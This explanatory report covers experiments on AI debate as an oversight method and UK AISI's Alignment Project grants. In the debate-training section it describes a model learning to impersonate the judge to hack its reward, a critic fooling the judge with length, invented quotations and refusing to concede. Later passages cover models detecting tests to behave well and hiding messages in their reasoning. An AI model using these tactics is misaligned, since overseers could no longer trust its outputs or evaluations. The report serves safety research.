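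Feedback works well in this market because everyone can see the price and a few minutes of excess demand usually do little harm. It suits the low-stakes setting of the debate safety case for the same reason. A commenter objected that AI agents could steal data or delete records long before a market that clears every five minutes could react.

*Alignment as Equilibrium Design* also treats alignment as a problem of incentives and correction, and argues that debates about human values can obscure this more basic technical problem. The discussion of that post raises a difficulty for the whole economic approach, which is that people can't reward a model for behaving well if they can't check whether it did. Its behaviour then depends on how it generalises from the cases they could check.

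## Does debate work as the theory assumes when it is tried?

The theorems about debate assume that the human judgement oracle answers reliably and that training brings the debaters close to the honest equilibrium. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mostly with much simpler games than the theory describes. In most experiments, the judge reads a short exchange and decides the whole question, whereas the judge in a recursive debate answers one small question at the end. The results show how well people and models judge arguments, but they don't directly measure how often a judge would get those small questions wrong.

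### Experiments up to 2024

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the text, but the judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right more often after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate also helped when the debaters were language models, and that human judges did better than model judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters in this setting.

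A debater who can see a hidden text may help the judge just by quoting the right sentence. Results were weaker without this advantage. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything.

### When a critic helps

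In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge that has all the information. One model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic. They tested five debater-judge pairs on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles.

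The judges' score gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, so approving everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence also made the judge less careful. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, because it often just summarised the critic's opinion. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues couldn't separate these conditions from general differences in ability.

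In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the theory relies on later rounds to lead the judge to a smaller question, and these rebuttals just added more argument about the same question.

### Training by debate

A judge who does well against an ordinary model may do badly against one trained for thousands of rounds to win the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model does the judging. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors to get a higher reward.

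The team trained one model to play both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, which received no training, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If Alice got six of the votes, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In the comparison condition, Alice faced the same judge without Bob. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

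Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The model's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it. When the researchers rewarded the model according to the right answers instead, its best accuracy was 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two results. The gain is modest, but a company without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding the later decline in accuracy would matter more to it than a slightly higher peak.

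Debate also let Bob exploit the judge. In early runs, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevents him from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

Bob didn't stay honest during training either. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for making Alice lose, so by late in training he rarely conceded. This game gives Bob no honest way to win when Alice is right. It therefore shows that an adversary can protect the judge, but not that honesty is each debater's best strategy.

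When the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. Extra rounds therefore helped during training, at least with a weak judge, although they had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

Alice was only slightly more capable than the judge, which could solve about 67% of the new problems on its own, compared with 74.7% for Alice at her best. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about debaters far stronger than their judge. The team also told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overcame the instruction. They call this a mild test. A model with a hidden goal of its own might hold back good moves (exploration hacking), which the experiment didn't test.

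Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with easier problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. More accurate solutions are therefore not enough to show that the judge is reliable.

### Did the debaters reach an equilibrium?

To see whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first. After about 40% of training, neither made consistent progress, and they didn't cycle through the same strategies, as players do in some games.

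This is encouraging, but the safety case needs a global equilibrium, and matches between neighbouring versions can't reveal a strategy that neither player has tried. The researchers also changed the game to see whether Bob could do better, giving him fixed solutions and rewarding him according to the right answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but made only slow progress when he had to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent to learn from. If so, the two assumptions are linked, because an unreliable judge also makes honest strategies harder to learn.

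It isn't clear how much it helps to train Bob, the critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them less accurate, but adding a critic reversed the effect. Selecting the most effective critiques had no clear further benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that critics that weren't trained alongside Alice were no better than having no critic.

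Both findings could be right. Choosing the best of 20 solutions exploits a judge's weaknesses far less than a long training run does, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic may help only when the optimization against the judge is stronger. Arcadia's main experiments also covered only 28 questions.

These experiments all used simpler games than prover-estimator debate, which UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* listed as empirically untested. Guan and Hou (2026) have since tried it with language models trained by reward in *When Debate Fails*. The players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into equilibria that conveyed no useful information. In a hypothetical equilibrium of this kind, Alice offers the same subclaims whatever the question, and Bob gives them all the same probability.

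Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the equilibrium that the incentives favour. This is direct evidence against the first claim in the safety case, that training reaches an approximate equilibrium. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires Bob to be considerably larger than Alice but doesn't address whether training will produce such a Bob. Their paper also came out a month before Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem. Further trials are needed to show whether a stronger estimator or a different training method solves the problem.

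### People and models as judges

The safety case assumes good human input, but people bring opinions to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied whether debate helps people assess claims despite their existing beliefs. They recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of comparisons with 507 people and several language models. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. A judge's general beliefs can affect which statement seems true. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s was only about researching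 them. About half the judges started with the correct general belief. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but not for Claude. Among people who consulted a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

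The human result is less impressive than it looks. The people who read debates began below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have improved their average. They finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group. The percentages imply roughly 80 or 90 people in each group, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the participants who read a debate before discussing it with others are added. In this larger pool, 61.3% were right after the debate.

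The 61% figure is still very low for a theory that treats the judge as an oracle. However, these people were judging whole claims outside their expertise, which a recursive protocol is meant to avoid.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are neither too close to the judge in ability nor too far above it. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters to benefit, and Gemma too weak to evaluate their arguments. If that is right, debate could stop working when the debaters are far more capable than people, which is when people need it most. But people did benefit, even though they are presumably further below the debaters than the commercial models are. Carro and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because they didn't vary the gap on its own.

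The safety case relies on a model to simulate human judges, and the results suggest that such a model may not respond to arguments as people do.

### Systematic human error

A systematic error is one that judges make repeatedly for the same reason, such as trusting a confident tone. Systematic errors can do far more damage in training than random errors that are equally common when it starts.

Suppose raters approve every correct answer, but also one wrong answer in ten. If they choose these wrong answers at random, the model gets the most reward by being right. Now suppose they approve only the wrong answers that cite a famous scientist, and a tenth of the model's wrong answers do so. The error rate is the same at first, but the model can learn to cite a famous scientist every time, and the raters will then approve all its wrong answers. Alice's impersonation of the judge spread in much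 the same way.

Recursion can make the problem worse, because a debater may be able to steer the argument towards a question that people get wrong. Even if people misjudge only one question in 10,000, those questions could decide many debates. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that diverse juries might help.

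UK AISI treats this as a problem of designing rules under which flawed judges still reward good answers. In its agenda, it asks whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's verdicts, let raters discuss their views or give them more time. It also asks how raters should use help from weaker AI systems, since they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. For debate, it suggests experiments with people to see whether cross-examination stops debaters from winning with ambiguous language.

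In an early study by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of people's majority verdict rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence produced a similar gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which judgements to keep. Among people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85% barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the judgements. A company that kept only confident judgements would have more accurate training data but much less of it, probably least of all on the hardest questions.

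Among model judges, panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In discussions among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports using diverse panels, although the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

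None of these debaters had trained to exploit the judges. A jury that corrects ordinary mistakes might still share a bias that a trained debater could find, and the average accuracy of its verdicts wouldn't reveal that bias. UK AISI also asks researchers to make small changes to debates with human participants and see whether the outcome changes. It wants them to try prover-estimator debate with people too. Such trials could reveal some shared biases before a company trains a model against judges who have them, but human debaters can't search for weaknesses as persistently as a model can over a long training run.

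## Who was funded, and what became of the programme?

The Alignment Project has held only one round of funding. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and led to 60 grants in February 2026. AISI planned a second round for summer 2026 but later called it unlikely. By then, several members of the team behind the fund had left to start their own research organisation.

### The terms

According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants could expect between £50,000 and £1 million for most projects. They could also request Amazon cloud computing credits, from a pool that the UK government valued at up to £5 million. Private investors offered money to people who wanted to turn their work into a product.

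In the first stage of the application, researchers had until 10 September 2025 to describe the problem and the expected results in up to 500 words each, and the budget in up to 200. AISI meant to announce a shortlist a week later. Each shortlisted applicant would then spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "Research Sponsor", a specialist assigned by AISI.

Having sponsors suited a fund that wanted people from other fields. A complexity theorist may know how to prove theorems about provers and verifiers but not which assumptions would make those theorems useful for training an AI system. Because the sponsors might steer proposals towards AISI's own ideas, AISI left the final assessment to a panel independent of them. Each backer could also score applications by its own criteria.

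Other terms were more awkward for theorists. AISI asked for "clear, tangible outputs" and planned to pay most grants monthly in arrears, provided that researchers reported on agreed milestones. Theorists cannot promise a proof by a set date the way a laboratory can promise a dataset. But they could propose other milestones, such as a report on which approaches had failed, and AISI was willing to agree a reporting schedule with each project.

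AISI's *How to apply* invited "independent" teams from anywhere in the world, but applicants had to name a university, a registered non-profit or a company. So a mathematician working alone would first have had to find or set up an organisation.

### The London conference

AISI also held an invitation-only conference in London from 29 to 31 October 2025 and helped with travel costs. In his message to Lean users that August, Irving said he wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on AI safety, including people who had never done so. He saw verification as a way to make the software around AI systems more secure and to check proofs about safety by computer. Such a check might have exposed the error in the theorem on prover-estimator debate before publication.

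After the conference, Irving (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he hoped it had helped create new "research bets". But AISI's deadline for full applications was 15 October, two weeks before the conference, so a newcomer who found a promising problem there would have had to wait for the second round.

### From 800 applications to 60 projects

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60, which was 59% of the shortlist and less than 8% of all applications. The first stage was therefore the hardest to pass, and assessors judged it on only about 1,200 words per project, or up to a million words in total.

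AISI had meant to decide by 19 November. On 27 November, Irving appealed for more funders. He wrote that he and the alignment team had found about 100 very promising proposals and were £13–17 million short.

By February, six more backers had joined, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, and the fund had grown by £12 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The 60 projects were in eight countries.

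OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make very capable AI safe, and says it wants to support ideas researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it leaves some grantees in an awkward position, because a theorist who proved that a common training method can't be made safe might be publishing bad news about a funder's products. OpenAI probably had no influence on the shortlist, since it seems to have joined after AISI drew it up. The trade publication Capacity raised a different concern in *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), which placed the pledges "amid questions over digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on.

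### Available or awarded?

In February, UK AISI said a total of £27 million was available for alignment research. The UK government later stated on the project's home page that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. If that much was awarded, the average grant was about £450,000 and little or nothing was left for another round. If £27 million was only the amount available, the projects may have received much less.

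Irving's appeal gives some reason to doubt that 60 grants used up the whole £27 million. If he measured the gap against the original £15 million, he needed £28–32 million for about 100 proposals, or roughly £300,000 each. At that average, 60 projects would cost about £18 million. But AISI may have chosen some of the more expensive proposals, and the £27 million may include computing credits.

The money also comes from more than one account. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced that two projects by its researchers Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang had received money through a programme run by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, one of the fund's backers. Calculating an exact total would require figures from each backer as well as from AISI.

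### What the theorists proposed

UK AISI described three projects in its announcement, and universities have publicised others. UK AISI and the universities chose which projects to publicise, so these examples can't be used to work out what share of the money went to theory. Six of them are largely theoretical, and each roughly matches part of the agenda, as described below.

| Project | Researchers | Nearest topic in the agenda |
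|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Prover-verifier games |
| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Incentives, information and memory |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Silverstein and Ganguli | Training dynamics |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Van Roy | How networks come to pursue unintended goals |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | Recovering hidden rewards from data |
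| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Smolin and Dworczak | When to rely on an AI's recommendations |

None of the six is mainly about debate, despite the space that the agenda gives it.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, comes closest. Its system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues its own agenda. The system also tracks the sources of its training data. If a manufacturer claims on its website that a drug is safe, the system should learn that the manufacturer claims this, not that the drug is safe.

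The design still depends on what the checker has learned, and on the components not hiding messages in their reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI's guidance for applicants excluded the sponsors from the final panel but didn't address applications from advisers' own organisations.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make training more predictable. Ordinary training is a little like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict which valley the ball will stop in. Without friction, the ball keeps moving, and for some landscapes physicists can calculate how much of its time it will spend in each region. Energy Conserving Descent, a training method that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, applies this idea to neural networks, so that the results follow a known probability distribution.

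Suppose a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one fit the training data equally well. If the distribution gave the simple one a 90% chance, a developer would know before training that the run would probably produce a misaligned model, and could look for settings that made the aligned solution more likely. Singular learning theory allows similar calculations for Bayesian learners, and a practical training method with a known distribution would make them more applicable to real training.

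However, the developer would still need to know which solutions were aligned. Silverstein and Ganguli must also find out whether the method works at a useful scale. They plan to test whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other, makes it faster and more accurate. They will then see whether they can use its predictability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions.

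Two other grants went to teams at Stanford, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy aims to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Such a model could make some disagreements about misalignment precise, because people would have to say which assumption they rejected. But a model general enough to cover every training process may be too vague to predict anything about a particular one.

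John Duchi leads the second project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. They ask what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. More data of the same kind may not be enough. For example, suppose 64% of raters choose answer A over answer B. If everyone was paying attention, 64% of people prefer A. But if half of the raters clicked at random, the other half must have chosen A 78% of the time. You couldn't tell which is true by collecting more votes. If you asked the same raters again and 25% changed their answer, you could work out that half were guessing, assuming that attentive raters never change their minds.

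The economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak received a grant for work on misalignment, robustness and trust, according to the Toulouse School of Economics (*Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). Bergemann and Morris have already published part of their theory.

### A grant for experiments

The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has a grant that pays five researchers to work full-time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to notice that somebody is testing it. The team will measure this ability and look for ways to reduce it. It plans to publish datasets, methods for examining a model's internals, and recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault.

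Test awareness can make a large set of tests almost uninformative. Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time when it doesn't detect a test. If it detects 95 out of 100 tests and behaves well in those, only the other five can reveal the problem. It has about a one in six chance of behaving well in all five and so passing the whole set.

The Tübingen team can study this in existing models, and other researchers can use its tools as soon as they are ready. But a method that hides the signs of a test from today's models may not work on a stronger one. Doubts like this led AISI to fund theory as well.

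### What people made of it

Two of the fund's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, strongly support its interest in proofs. Both work in the fields that would supply them. In a statement AISI published, Lincoln argues that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". Training searches for anything that raises the reward, so it will tend to find the rare case in which a safety measure fails. Goldwasser stresses human attackers, because AI is an attractive target. Both arguments are good reasons to want worst-case guarantees, but neither shows that anyone can prove them for a large neural network.

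Zico Kolter, another adviser, is more cautious. He thinks the general goals of alignment may be simple to state but that making them concrete will take a lot more research. This matters especially for theorists, because they can't prove that a system is safe until somebody has defined "safe".

One online commenter outside AISI called the agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad, and didn't think £15 million was a huge sum. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives figures for comparison. Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's £15 million, worth about $20 million, was therefore a substantial addition, although AISI would pay it out over more than one year. It was only about a quarter of the £59 million that ARIA, a British government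 research agency, had set aside for its Safeguarded AI programme.

### From AISI to Resolution

In 2026, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research. He called AISI his favourite job so far and said he would stay on as an adviser.

But he had changed his mind about where safety research should happen. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which have the strongest models and the most computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments require those resources, but he thinks the companies have settled on a narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups might find others that work.

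The new organisation launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts joined from AISI's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers were due to follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a singular learning theory group whose research Irving had singled out in his invitation to the London conference. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described Sequent's plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced that the organisation would be renamed Resolution because a friend had recently founded a software verification company called Sequent.

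The founders set out their plans in a post by Sequent. They want reasons for confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it, and they don't think experiments at AI companies will provide those reasons. Like AISI's alignment team in 2025, they hope for asymptotic guarantees, though they don't aim to prove any for neural networks themselves. They admit they know of no single approach that is likely to succeed.

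Their list of possible research areas includes scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments and game theory, all of which are in the agenda. But the Alignment Project spread its money across 60 teams, while Resolution wants to bring theorists together in one place. The founders argue that ideas from different fields need to mix often. For example, learning theorists might show whether training can reach the honest equilibrium of a debate, and the debate's designers could then change its rules. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they can exchange ideas only six times.

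The founders also expect to rely heavily on AI systems to do research, which requires money for computing and enough security for companies to trust them with unreleased models. They think theory will help filter out bad results. Suppose an AI system suggests 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones pass an experimental test. Only 10 of the 109 ideas that pass are good. Adding an equally accurate theoretical check, with errors independent of the experiment's, leaves about 20 ideas, half of them good. The founders warn that some mistakes by AI systems will be very hard to catch, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

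Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate used for OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, the full grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times what AISI had raised for all its grants.

One large organisation may be worse for people at the start of their careers. Resolution's founders don't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and they acknowledge they may compete with other groups for the few experienced ones. A university project can train doctoral students, and AISI's sponsors could help mathematicians who were new to alignment. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, which might partly make up for this.

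### No second round in 2026

When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer, and it still expected this in March. By 13 August, the home page carried a notice that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

The notice gives no reason. If AISI really had awarded all £27 million, it would have needed to raise more money for another round. It had also lost some of the people who ran the first one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri had feared that funding outside research would overstretch AISI's technical staff, and a smaller alignment team would have had to handle a second round of 800 applications while supporting the existing projects. Later in August, Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who had helped to set up AISI, became its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds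 new executives to top team* (2026).

The existing grants don't depend on a second round, and the one in Tübingen should run until about 2028. AISI expects to offer more academic grants, but it hasn't committed them to alignment theory.
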